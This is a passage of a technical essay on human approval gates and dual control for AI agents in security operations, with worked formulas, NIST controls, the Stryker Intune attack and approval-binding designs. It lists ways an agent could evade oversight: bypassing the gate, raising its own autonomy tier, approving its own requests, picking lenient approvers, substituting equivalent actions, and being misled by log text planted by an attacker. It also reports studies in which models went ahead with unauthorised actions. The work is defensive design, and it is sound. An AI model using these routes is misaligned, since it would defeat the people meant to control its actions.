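| 0 | About 0 | Nothing; analysts work by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Advise |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Act once a person approves critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Act alone, except in unusual cases |
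| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Act with minimal oversight |

Two cases show how the formula behaves. The inputs are illustrative, and both weights are 0.5. Blocking an address that is known to be malicious is a simple, low-risk task, so let C = 0.2, R = 0.2 and T = 0.8:

A = 1 − (0.1 + 0.1)(0.2) = 0.96

This is Level 4, and it agrees with the range of 0.8 to 1.0 that Mohsin and colleagues give for the same task. For isolating a domain controller, let C = 0.8, R = 1.0 and T = 0.4:

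A = 1 − (0.4 + 0.5)(0.6) = 0.46

This is Level 2, so a person has to approve the isolation. But if trust rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, A becomes 0.91 and the agent may isolate the domain controller with minimal oversight, even though the action is just as dangerous. When trust reaches 1, the last term becomes zero and the formula gives full autonomy for every action. A SOC that used the formula would need a separate cap for Tier 0 assets.

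The weights, λ₁ and λ₂, can affect A as much as the facts about the action. In the domain controller case with trust at 0.4, reducing both weights to 0.3 raises A to 0.68, which falls in the gap between Levels 2 and 3. Raising both to 1 gives −0.08, an invalid result outside the scale for A. This can happen because Mohsin and colleagues require each weight to be between 0 and 1 but do not require the two to add up to 1.

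A SOC could choose the weights by asking experienced analysts to assign levels to a hundred past actions and finding the values that best reproduce their answers. The formula would then apply the analysts' judgement consistently, even when none of them is available. However, their judgement could still be wrong, and the results would still depend on somebody's estimates of complexity and risk.

The trust score is itself a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, its past performance, and its certainty. With equal weights, an agent that scores 1.0 for explanation, 0.9 for certainty and 0.2 for past performance has a trust score of 0.7. In the domain controller case, that raises A to 0.73, which is Level 3, so the agent could act alone despite its poor record. Language models can write convincing explanations of wrong conclusions, so past performance should probably count for much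 more than the other two factors.

Even a good record can become outdated. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, points out in *The future of governing AI agents* that a new language model may reason differently about the same alert, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Elastic proposes documenting the investigation method separately from the model and testing whether each new model follows it. A SOC that uses a trust score should at least lower it whenever the model changes.

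Mohsin and colleagues tried their framework in simulated attacks on a port, using an AI assistant called CyberAlly. Analysts checked all its output at first and gave it more freedom as it proved accurate. The researchers report that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes and false positives from 70% to 35%. The results support expanding an assistant's permissions gradually, at least in an exercise. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because the researchers attribute the changes in autonomy to the analysts' growing confidence rather than calculating them from values of A.

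### Where reversible containment falls

Two designs from 2026 sort actions into three tiers without a formula. One is *SENTINEL-RL*, published in September. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, May 2026) describes the other, which is intended for banks and other financial companies. The table compares both designs with AiSOC at L3.

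| Action | *SENTINEL-RL* | Fatouros and colleagues | AiSOC at L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Runs alone | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| End a login session | Runs after a second AI agent checks the reasoning | An analyst countersigns | A person approves |
| Isolate a host | A person approves | An analyst countersigns, or a named person approves if there are side effects | A person approves |

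All three designs let an agent gather information freely. The two three-tier designs also require a person to approve anything that is hard to reverse, but they differ on reversible containment, which covers many of the actions a SOC needs most urgently. *SENTINEL-RL* lets the agent quarantine an inbox once a "critic" agent has confirmed that the evidence supports it, while Fatouros and colleagues require an analyst's countersignature. Their stricter rule suits a financial company, where one analyst's action may affect customers or create a duty to notify a regulator.

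*SENTINEL-RL* is inconsistent about whether reversible containment needs human approval. In its description of the tiers, reversible containment runs automatically, but in its description of the user interface, no change to infrastructure can happen until a person clicks an approval button. Its summary of controls also requires human approval for any configuration change. Anyone who builds the system has to choose between the two versions, and the stricter one is the safer starting point.

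The designs also differ on what counts as reversible, but approval for isolating a host is common even where the command is easy to undo. *SENTINEL-RL* lists disconnecting a host as irreversible. The *Host Actions* documentation for Triage Warden, another response tool, describes a command that reconnects an isolated host, yet isolation typically needs approval there too. Cisco offers a workflow that isolates a host only after a tier 2 approver agrees.

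*Automated Response Playbook Criteria* sets out conditions for isolating a host automatically, including a high-confidence alert from the EDR tool. It also advises checking how important the machine is and keeps people involved for critical systems. A workstation with confirmed ransomware could therefore be isolated automatically, but a person would decide whether to isolate a domain controller with the same alert.

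Fatouros and colleagues give an example in which the middle tier has a drawback. An email appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the case as medium severity, with a confidence of 0.71, and recommends holding the payment. Holding a payment is reversible, but the case falls in the middle tier, so the workflow stops until an analyst countersigns. If the payment is due to go out before then, the delay lets the money go to the fraudster.

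Their top tier covers containment with side effects, as well as actions that affect customers or legally bind the company. Nearly all containment has some side effect, so a team would have to define how large the effect must be to qualify. The top tier requires a written justification but only one named approver. *SENTINEL-RL* also requires only one person's approval at its highest tier.

### What an approval level can hide

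All such levels rank actions by risk without showing how much riskier one is than another. Suppose one in ten laptop isolations is a mistake that loses 20 hours of work, while one in a hundred login server isolations is a mistake that loses 20,000 hours. The average loss per isolation is then 2 hours for a laptop and 200 for a login server, but AiSOC rates both actions as HIGH.

One defence of levels is that they only need to determine who approves an action. If one analyst should approve both isolations, a more exact measure of harm would not change who approves them. Numerical scores may not measure harm more exactly anyway. Nobody has shown that an action scored 9.5 does 36% more harm than one scored 7.0.

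The reply works only if the same approver is suitable for every action within a level. That isn't true here, because a SOC might reasonably want two people to approve isolating the login server but not every other HIGH action. The SOC can solve this without scoring every action precisely by splitting the HIGH class by something it can count, such as the number of people who would lose access.

Another objection is that levels do not limit repetition. AiSOC's gate rates each action separately, so at L3 an agent could block 500 addresses one at a time without needing approval. Fleming and colleagues partly avoid this by scoring a whole task in advance, but the maximum does not increase with the number of steps, and an agent could also submit many small tasks.

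Different actions can also have nearly the same effect. At L3, AiSOC's agent cannot isolate a server, but it can block the server's address at the firewall, which would cut the server off from everything that reaches it that way. It also cannot disable an account, but it can reset the password, which locks the user out until they receive a new one. An agent that chose these substitutes would stay within its tier while causing much of the harm the tier is supposed to prevent.

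The hourly cap on actions that Security Boulevard recommends would catch the 500 blocked addresses, but it could miss a few harmful substitutes. AWS recommends basing risk ratings on the type of action, its target, how often the agent makes requests and any recent anomalies. A SOC could also limit the number of accounts and machines that an agent affects in an hour, whichever commands it uses, and require approval above that number. Any such limit could delay legitimate responses, because a fast-spreading attack may require hundreds of isolations in an hour. An attacker could also set off minor responses to use up the allowance before the main attack. The SOC should therefore page somebody immediately when an agent reaches the limit.

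Approval levels can also miss the harm of doing nothing. Elastic gives the example of an agent that dismisses every alert as a false positive. The agent never needs approval, because closing alerts is within its permissions, but it lets every attacker through. In May 2026, AiSOC gave a confidence threshold of 0.90 for blocking an address and 0.60 for closing an alert. The lower figure is reasonable if the main concern is disruption, but wrongly closing an alert about a real intruder can do far more damage than wrongly blocking an address. A SOC can check for wrongly closed alerts by having analysts re-examine a random sample of those the agent has closed.

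### Why fixed rules should have the final say

The designs also differ in what assigns the level. AiSOC's gate follows fixed rules. Fleming and colleagues propose having a language model calculate the risk, and Fatouros and colleagues have the main AI agent choose the tier. A model can interpret a task that no rule covers, but an attacker may have written some of the text it reads.

AWS considers this a reason not to let a model make the final decision on risk. An intruder could add a line to a server's log stating that the machine is an unused test server. A model that reads the log might then rate isolating the server as low risk and let the agent proceed. A fixed rule would instead check the asset inventory, which lists the server as handling payments, and require approval. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules determine the risk level. A model may contribute a rating, but the rules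 must check it.

Fixed rules fail when the inventory is wrong, and they need a default for actions they do not recognise, which should be to ask a person. They are also secure only if they get their facts independently of the agent. If the agent reports that the target is a test server, the attacker's text can still influence the decision through that report.

One way to combine the rules with a model is to let the model raise the approval level but never lower it. An action that needs one approver under the rules still needs one when the model detects no danger. If the model flags something unusual about an action that the rules would let run, a person reviews it. An attacker could still plant text to delay a response, as with G8TED's "deny" outcome, but could not use it to remove an approval that the rules require.

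The design from Fleming and colleagues would need only a small change to work this way. Ordinary software could calculate the risk score instead of the judge, since this only requires finding the highest number in a list. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the judge through the task description, and they leave defences to future work. With this change, a manipulated judge could lower the score only by leaving the risky tool off the list of permissions, and the agent then could not use that tool. A request could still go to a person when the judge is uncertain, but low uncertainty could not override a high risk score.

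Fatouros and colleagues plan to test how well their agent chooses tiers, but had not done so when they published the design. They would compare its choices with correct answers prepared in advance and require a score of at least 0.9 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each tier equal weight. That standard is too lenient for a security control because macro-F1 does not distinguish between sending a log search to a senior approver and letting a dangerous containment action run without approval. An agent could pass while making a few errors of the second kind, so the test should also set a near-zero limit on actions placed in too low a tier.

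## What dual control requires

Dual control requires two authorised people to agree independently before anyone carries out an action. One analyst approving twice does not meet this requirement, nor does a manager who signs whatever the analyst has already signed, because the manager has not judged the action independently. The requirement is harder to apply when an AI agent makes the request, because the SOC must decide whether the agent, or another AI that checks it, counts as one of the two approvers.

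### Origins and related controls

The best-known example of dual control is the launch procedure for US Minuteman nuclear missiles. Two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code sealed in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, the officers turn two keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same. Banks protect vaults more simply, by giving two employees different keys or different parts of the combination.

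These procedures stop one person from acting alone, but they do not test whether the action is wise. The launch officers check that the order is genuine, not whether the president should have given it. Approvers in a SOC have a harder job, because a request to isolate a server can be a mistake even when it comes from the right agent through the right channel.

Several other controls also involve more than one person, and people often use their names loosely.

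| Control | What it requires | How it differs from dual control |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Two authorised people stay present throughout a task, such as work on a weapon. | It concerns presence, so one person may only watch. |
| Separation of duties | Different people hold different parts of a process. | One person may still decide each part alone. |
| Maker-checker | One person enters a transaction, such as a bank transfer, and another confirms it. | It amounts to dual control only if the maker is also a person who has judged the transaction. |
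| k-of-n approval | Any k members of a group of n people approve. | The number can be higher or lower than two. Approval by any two of five people is dual control if the two decide independently. |

Separation of duties can support dual control but does not replace it. One example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, is to keep the staff who administer access away from audit functions. Otherwise, one administrator could add a friend to the list of approvers and then delete the record of the change.

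### The NIST control

NIST lists dual authorisation as control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires an organisation to "enforce dual authorization for" the privileged commands or other actions it names. According to NIST's discussion of the control, such mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute." NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion.

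An organisation could comply with the dual-control requirement by naming a single command. In a SOC, the action-risk model determines which actions the requirement covers, so the control's effectiveness depends on that selection.

AC-3(2) does not require the approvers to examine the evidence separately, or even to understand the command. NIST requires more in CM-5(4), a related control for changes to important systems. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires both people to have the expertise to determine whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and makes both accountable for the change. That standard is better for isolating a domain controller, because an approver who doesn't know what the machine does can't judge the request.

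NIST has also changed its position on emergencies. Under the older wording, preserved in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organisations did not require dual authorisation when an immediate response was needed to protect public or environmental safety. Under the current wording, they should consider the risk of using it in such cases. A water company that once had a clear exemption for an urgent shutdown now has to decide beforehand whether the shutdown can safely wait for a second approver. Neither version covers ordinary business losses, which delays can also cause.

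### Who counts when an agent proposes

Suppose an agent concludes at 2 a.m. that an intruder has taken over a domain controller, and asks to isolate the server. A SOC could check the request in at least four ways.

| Who checks the request | Do two authorised people approve, as in AC-3(2)? | Do two people judge independently? | Is it dual control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plus one person | No | No | No |
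| The agent, a second AI and one person | No | No | No |
| Two people who read the same AI summary | Yes | No | No, though neither can act alone |
| Two people who check the evidence separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maker-checker prevents theft by having one bank employee enter a transfer and another confirm it, so that neither can steal without the other's help or carelessness. The argument for counting an agent as one of the two approvers extends this to an agent that enters an isolation request and an analyst who confirms it. But an analyst who can instruct the agent could tell it to propose the isolation and then approve the proposal, controlling both steps. Under CM-5(4), both approvers should also be accountable for mistakes, which an agent can't be.

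A SOC can partly fix this by barring whoever instructed the agent from approving its requests. This ensures that a second person is involved when an analyst started the work. The rule makes no difference when an alert triggered the agent, because the approver is then the only person involved.

A second AI can still be useful. If a critic agent like the one in *SENTINEL-RL* can block requests but never approve them, a bad request has to get past both the critic and the analyst. However, the two AIs may make the same mistake, especially if they run on the same language model. A dishonest analyst would also still not need another person's agreement.

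Two people with the authority to approve satisfy the wording of AC-3(2) even if they read the same AI summary, but they do not act independently, because the agent has chosen what both of them see. If the summary describes a domain controller as an unused test server, both have the same wrong reason to approve. The arrangement therefore protects much better against a dishonest analyst than against a wrong summary.

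Two people who check the evidence separately meet the full definition of dual control. For the domain controller, each would open the EDR tool's record and the asset inventory directly, without going through the agent, and record a decision before seeing the other's. Each also needs to be free to refuse, which is difficult if one manages the other. Even these approvers are not perfectly independent, because an attacker who has altered the EDR record can mislead both of them. It therefore helps if one starts from a different source, such as the firewall logs.

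A SOC might prefer to divide the questions, with a security analyst confirming that the attack is real and the engineer who runs the server judging what isolation would break. This uses each person's expertise, but only one person checks each question, so nobody can catch a mistake the analyst makes about the attack. This is closer to separation of duties than to dual control. It may still be the best choice on a night shift when no two people available can judge both questions.

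Most published designs for SOC agents, including *SENTINEL-RL*, AiSOC and the one from Fatouros and colleagues, require only one human approver. Staffing is a likely reason, since a small SOC may have only one analyst on duty overnight. This may be a reasonable choice, but it means that "human approval" in these designs is one person's judgement, usually of a case that the agent has prepared.

### What a second approver adds

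The benefit of a second approver depends heavily on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let m be the probability that one approver misses a bad request, meaning that the approver lets it through. Let r be the correlation between the two approvers' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same requests. If both approvers have the same m, then:

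P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

m² is the probability that both misses occur if they are independent. The other term is the covariance of the misses, which equals their correlation multiplied by m(1 − m), the variance of a single miss-or-catch outcome.

Suppose each approver misses 20% of bad requests. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%:

0.2² + 0 = 0.04

If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 12%:

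0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

In the correlated case, when one approver misses a bad request, the other also misses it 60% of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.2). A SOC that expected the second approver to catch four-fifths of the remaining errors would find that they caught only two-fifths. These inputs are illustrative, and realistic values have to come from experiments on people who check in pairs.

A second approver also refuses more good requests. If each wrongly refuses 5% and their refusals are unrelated, requiring both to agree refuses 9.75%:

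1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

If the approvers' wrong refusals have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 7.4%, because the approvers more often refuse the same requests. The table applies these rates to 1,000 agent requests, 20 of them bad.

| Approvers | Bad requests approved, out of 20 | Good requests refused, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 49 |
| Two, correlation 0 | 0.8 | 96 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 2.4 | 72 |

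In both two-person cases, the SOC wrongly refuses about 15 more good requests for every additional bad one it stops. Correlation between the two people's errors reduces the additional stops and the additional wrong refusals in the same proportion, as long as it is equal for misses and wrong refusals. The second person has to read all 1,000 requests either way, so a pair who think alike take as much staff time as an independent pair but stop fewer bad requests.

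Fifteen mistaken refusals would be hard to justify if they saved one laptop user 20 hours of work. They could be justified if the bad request would have cut off a login server and lost staff 20,000 hours of work, unless the refusals leave real attackers in control of other servers. This is a reason to reserve dual control for a few actions rather than apply it to everything above a low risk level.

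Under k-of-n approval, a SOC also has to decide what a refusal does. Suppose any two of five people can approve a request, even if another refuses it. If all five review it independently and each misses 20% of bad requests, a bad request has about a 26% chance of being approved, compared with 20% for a single approver. A larger pool makes it easier to find an approver at night, but one refusal should end the request or send it to someone more senior.

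### Dishonest insiders and shared mistakes

The formula assumes that both approvers are honest. A dishonest analyst approves every bad request, so only the other approver can stop it. That approver misses 20% of bad requests in the example, so requiring a second person cuts the dishonest analyst's chance of success from 100% to 20%. When two honest approvers share a source of error and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second person cuts the risk only from 20% to 12%.

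The 20% may be too low for a dishonest insider, who can write a convincing justification and wait for a careless colleague's shift, or recruit the colleague. But the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* justifies such controls generally on the grounds that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one.

Dual control is a strong defence against one stolen login, because the thief controls only one of the approvals, as a dishonest insider would. It is weak against an attacker who plants text in a log, unless the approvers look beyond the agent's summary. The planted text can mislead the agent and, through the summary, everyone who reads it, so the effect resembles a shared mistake.

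To protect against stolen logins, dual control also requires that no attacker control two accounts that can approve an action. Approval software identifies accounts, not the people using them, so one attacker with two accounts can supply both approvals.

### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Stryker, a US medical technology company. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack temporarily affected manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and that Stryker later told investors it had a material impact on first-quarter earnings. The attackers appear to have used Microsoft Intune, a service that lets a company manage its computers and phones remotely. Intune's wipe command erases a device.

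The most detailed account comes from a BleepingComputer report, reproduced by Fixed Intel, which cites an unnamed source familiar with the attack. According to this source, the attacker took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, the most privileged kind in a company's Microsoft environment. The attacker then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC. That is more than 400 a minute, so staff who noticed the first few would have had little time to save the rest. Some employees had enrolled their own devices and lost personal data.

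CISA (2026) confirmed that the attack affected Stryker's Microsoft environment, and warned other organisations about attackers who misuse legitimate device-management software. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the attackers wiped thousands of devices through Intune. But SOCRadar, a security company, notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full sequence of events. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that Handala, the group that claimed the attack, put the number of wiped systems at more than 200,000, though the group has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

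Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 March, states that investigators found a malicious file. The attacker had used it to run commands and hide activity, although it could not spread. Early reports had wrongly said that the attack involved no malware, which management also believed at first. Requiring approval for wipe commands would have addressed only the last stage of this longer intrusion.

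### How Multi Admin Approval works

A week after the attack, CISA advised organisations to limit administrators' permissions, adopt phishing-resistant logins, and turn on Multi Admin Approval in Intune, which holds selected changes until a second administrative account approves them. CISA had recommended the feature a year earlier in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025), but that guidance mentioned apps, scripts and the approval policies themselves, not wipes. In an undated reply below a blog post last updated in May 2025, Microsoft's support team told a customer that approval for wipes should have been fully rolled out. CISA's alert does not state whether Stryker had turned it on.

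Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the steps for a protected command such as a wipe:

1. An administrator requests the wipe and writes a justification.
2. Intune holds the command. It does not notify anyone, so the administrator has to contact an approver if the request is urgent.
3. A different administrator, who belongs to a group of approvers chosen by the organisation, reads the request and approves or rejects it. Even a Global Administrator cannot approve their own request.
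4. After approval, the original administrator returns to the request and selects "Complete", and Intune carries out the wipe. A request that stalls for three days expires.

When a person makes the request, two administrators have to agree, which satisfies AC-3(2). Whether they judge independently depends on the approver. An approver who reads only the justification relies on the requester's account, just as an approver in a SOC might rely on an agent's summary.

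Each policy covers one type of change, so an organisation that requires approval only for device wipes leaves other routes open to attackers. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, warns that an attacker who can't wipe devices may instead send them a malicious script. Requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles closes another route, but Microsoft warns that it can create a deadlock, in which nobody can set up the roles that the approvals depend on until someone deletes the policy.

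### Would it have stopped the attack?

Reinhard argues that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack "dead in its tracks", but later in the same article writes that the feature gives no protection against a compromised Global Administrator. Both statements can be right if they refer to different attackers.

An attacker with one stolen account that could wipe devices but not create administrators would have needed another administrator to approve the wipes. A request to erase thousands of devices overnight would probably have looked suspicious to that administrator, so the approval requirement would very likely have stopped the attack.

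The attacker in BleepingComputer's report had more power. Reinhard explains that a Global Administrator can create a second account, add it to the group of approvers and use it to approve the first account's requests. Intune would treat the accounts as two administrators, although one person controlled both. If the unnamed source is right, Multi Admin Approval would have forced the attacker to take extra steps and leave more traces in the logs, but would not have reliably prevented the wiping.

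In March, Intune's Multi Admin Approval also did not cover commands from applications that log in as themselves rather than on behalf of a user. An attacker who controlled such an application with the right permissions could have wiped devices without approval. Microsoft closed this gap in June, according to *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026).

The remaining weakness is that one account can appoint the approvers. Microsoft (2026) recommends limiting the use of Global Administrator accounts, granting such privileges only for a set time, and requiring approval for role changes as well as wipes. It also advises organisations to decide who can approve during an incident and to document an emergency route, with a review afterwards. An organisation could also alert somebody outside the administrators' team whenever the group of approvers changes.

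### When the requester is an agent

The June change also determines how Multi Admin Approval treats AI agents. An agent that logs in as an application can request a wipe but never approve one, according to Microsoft's instructions for automated calls. An administrator has to approve the request, and the agent then resubmits it with a code from Intune.

This prevents agents from approving each other's requests, but it also means that an action such as a wipe requires two people when an administrator requests it and only one when an agent does. If the agent uses an analyst's login instead, the log shows two administrators, even if the analyst never looked at the request.

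Organisations can also exempt a named application from the policy if a second administrator approves the exemption. Reinhard considers this the more realistic option for fully automated work. For an agent with permission to wipe devices, though, the administrator would approve the exemption once, and Intune would then carry out every wipe the agent requested without further approval.

Multi Admin Approval also leaves out some of the most common response actions. The device actions it protects are wipe, retire (which removes a device from the company's management) and delete, and Microsoft's list does not include isolating a computer or disabling a user's account. A SOC that wants two people to approve an agent's request to isolate a domain controller needs other software to enforce that rule.

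## How an approval is requested, bound to the action and enforced

A SOC that wants an agent to get two people's approval before isolating a server needs an approval gate, which holds a proposed action until the right people approve it. A policy engine, which is software outside the AI model, applies fixed rules to each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or holds it at the gate. These controls protect the organisation only if the agent cannot bypass the gate and the action that runs is the one people approved.

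### One request from proposal to rollback

Suppose an analyst on the night shift asks an agent to look into an alert from a payroll server. At 2:10 a.m. the agent finds a program encrypting files there. Salaries are due to go out at 6 a.m., and the company requires dual control for isolating this server. The request could proceed as follows:

1. The agent submits a typed proposal, a form with fixed fields. It gives the action (`endpoint.isolate_host`), the server's device number, the connections to cut and the alerts that support the request. The policy engine rejects the form if a field is missing or invalid.
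2. The policy engine looks up the server in the asset inventory and applies the rule that two people must approve.
3. The engine takes the people with authority over servers from the on-call list. It leaves out the analyst who set the agent to work and notifies the other three.
4. Each approver opens a page with the exact action, its likely effect on the salary run, and links to the original EDR and inventory records.
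5. One person approves at 2:16 and another at 2:19, neither having seen the other's answer. A refusal would have ended the request.
6. The gate checks that both approvals are still valid and that the server's role has not changed. It then sends the isolation command and marks the approvals as used.
7. The gate asks the EDR tool whether the isolation worked, and a separate monitor tests whether the server still answers on the network.
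8. If the program turns out to be a new backup tool, an authorised person reconnects the server.

Approvers may want to change a request instead of accepting or refusing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes how LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject an action. Under dual control, if the second approver edits the isolation so that the server can still reach the bank, the first has approved a different action. The gate has to cancel the first approval and ask again.

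Rollback needs its own rule. AiSOC stores the data for undoing each action, but whether the undo works depends on the outside product that performs it. An attacker who is still on an isolated server would benefit if it were reconnected, so the agent should not be able to reconnect it alone. But requiring two approvals again could prolong an outage caused by a mistaken isolation. One compromise is for the original request to name a person who may reverse the isolation without a second approver.

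### Binding the approval to one action

Agents in real products have taken actions that their approvals did not cover. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, the action that ran was outside the scope of the approval. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy.

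European payment regulation binds a payer's approval to a specific amount and payee. Under its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see both, and the authentication code must be specific to them. A code for paying a supplier €500 therefore cannot authorise €5,000 or a different payee. The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation leaves the technical method open.

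*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to bind an approval to the action an agent requests. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and Schrock's company develops the protocol. Software writes the request in a prescribed format and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. Each approver signs a record containing the hash, and the system that carries out the action recomputes the hash. If the agent replaced the payroll server's device number with another server's after the approval, the hashes would differ and the system would refuse the action.

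In Schrock's example, a bank transfer of $2.4 million needs two approvals, and each expires after 15 minutes. An approval also works only once, so the agent can't reuse it to isolate the payroll server again minutes after someone has reconnected the server. Enforcing single use requires a shared record of used approvals, because two systems with separate records could each accept the same approval.

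A short expiry limits how much can change before the action runs, but the facts can change within minutes. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines this problem in self-adjusting software, where an approval can become outdated without anyone interfering with it. Suppose two people approve isolating the payroll server because a standby server can run the salary payments. At 2:20 the standby fails. The action, target and signatures are unchanged, but the main reason for accepting the risk no longer applies.

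Santos-Grueiro proposes attaching to each approval the facts it depends on, and checking everything again when the action takes effect. The gate must find a single approval for which every condition holds, because separate checks could be satisfied by different requests. In the payroll case, suppose the agent submits a new request after the standby fails, and two people approve it on the new facts and then withdraw their approval. A gate that checks separately for a live approval and an up-to-date set of facts could take the approval from the first request and the facts from the second. It could then allow the server to be isolated without a standby, even though nobody currently approves that.

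Someone still has to list the facts whose change would cancel an approval. If every change to a log cancelled it, the approval would always lapse during an attack. But if the list omitted the standby server, the approval would remain valid even after the standby failed. For the payroll server, the list could be short: the server's role in the inventory, the state of the standby, and whether the EDR tool still reports the encryption.

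The check and the action also have to happen as one operation, or the facts could change between them. This is easiest when the system that carries out the action checks the approval itself. If the EDR tool cannot do that, the gate can only check immediately before it sends the command, which leaves a brief gap.

Santos-Grueiro found that agents are unreliable at this checking. In 18 tasks with five language models, the instructions stated the authorisation rule, and approval or other conditions changed while the agent worked. When they were not told of the change, all five models mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions, even when they could have found it by looking. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these actions by three models, but fewer by the other two.

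Enforcement outside the model worked better. In coding tasks where someone had withdrawn approval for publishing to a live system, a service that checked only the state of the files accepted all 12 unauthorised changes, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. The checks added less than a millisecond on average, a negligible delay compared with the minutes people take to answer. The experiments used ordinary business services and coding tasks, so they support the method but do not show how well existing security tools can apply it.

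### Keeping the agent from bypassing the gate

The agent can bypass all of these checks if it can send the isolation command directly to the EDR tool. The gate should hold the only login that can isolate the payroll server, and the agent's login should let it read alerts and submit proposals. An agent that can run commands on an analyst's computer might find a saved administrator password there, so the SOC has to remove such routes too.

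Fatouros and colleagues keep permissions in a record outside the agent's prompt. The record lists the tools and data the agent may use and has an expiry time. Software requires the record at every step and refuses access without it. One component can pass narrower permissions to the next but never broader ones. Text that persuades the agent that it is an administrator therefore gives it no new permissions, though such text could still lead the agent to misuse those it has.

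Schrock treats a check in the system that performs the action as stronger than one in software placed in front of it. Intune's Multi Admin Approval is the stronger kind, because Intune both holds the wipe command and carries it out. A check in front of the tools is easier to add across many products. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification takes this second approach, defining eight points in an agent's run at which a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. The program that hosts the agent enforces the result, and the specification also covers what happens when the policy check itself fails.

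The agent must not be able to approve its own requests, and this depends partly on how the approval system is configured. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* describes an option that automatically approves an action when the user who started it is also an approver. If an agent ran under an approver's account with this option on, its own request could count as one of the two approvals. An agent that could choose its approvers might also pick the two people who refuse least often. Schrock's draft bars whoever made the request from approving it and requires the policy to select the approvers.

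The agent should not be able to change the policy either. In AiSOC, one call to the software changes the organisation's autonomy tier, and the new tier applies from the next action. An agent with a login that permits this call could raise its own tier and then act without asking for approval. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) and partner agencies published guidance that calls for strict control of agents' privileges. CyberScoop reports that the guidance makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need approval. Changes to the rules or the list of approvers should also need approval. Under Schrock's draft, an approval lapses if the policy changes after people sign.

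### Pausing the workflow and waiting for an answer

AWS describes how to pause an agent's workflow until a reviewer approves or rejects a request. Before pausing, the workflow issues a token, a code that identifies the paused step. A separate approval application shows the reviewer the request and returns the token with the decision, and the workflow then continues or fails. The application holds the login needed to resume the workflow, so reviewers don't need to handle it.

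AWS also offers a simpler method in which the agent's own user answers yes or no. This suits a person asking an agent to change their own booking, but it could not provide dual control in the payroll case.

Reviewers need more than the proposed action. AWS advises storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the potential consequences before notifying anyone, and making the deciding facts stand out. For the payroll server, the 6 a.m. salary run should be at the top of the page.

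The workflow also needs a time limit and backup approvers. In Splunk's SOAR platform, a request goes first to the primary approvers for the machine or tool concerned. If too few respond by the deadline, it goes to secondary approvers and then to executives, with a new deadline each time. Administrators set the deadline in minutes for each level of severity. With a 15-minute deadline, a request that nobody answered would expire after 45 minutes, and the action would not run.

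AWS likewise describes blocking as the typical fallback. This is sensible for payments, because a company can usually pay a day late but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. It can be the wrong default for containment, because an intruder working at the average rate reported for the Stryker attack could wipe nearly 20,000 devices in 45 minutes. Blocking can also be wrong in finance, as with the hold on the suspicious €184,000 transfer.

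Sophos, a security company that responds to attacks on its customers' behalf, offers the opposite default. According to its *MDR threat response*, customers can choose a mode in which Sophos staff need written authorisation before they act. In that mode, customers can tick a box that lets staff act anyway if they have phoned every contact and nobody has responded. This is only a partial precedent for agents, because a Sophos analyst still judges the case, whereas no person has judged it when an agent acts because a timer ran out.

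Attackers can exploit both defaults. If an unanswered request blocks the response, an intruder can attack on a public holiday or flood the approvers' phones with calls. If an unanswered request lets the response proceed, someone who wants to cause an outage can stage a convincing attack, as Enriquez did against Defender, and wait for the deadline.

A SOC could reduce both risks by making the timeout trigger a smaller action that the system's owners agreed to in advance. For example, the gate could block file sharing between the payroll server and other machines for 30 minutes while it keeps calling people. This could slow the spread without stopping the salary run, but it would not save the files on the server.

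### Standing approvals

Pre-authorisation avoids the wait for approval, because people approve a defined kind of action on defined targets before any attack. AWS points out that this moves human judgement from when the action is taken to when permission is granted. The person granting permission can judge only the cases they can foresee.

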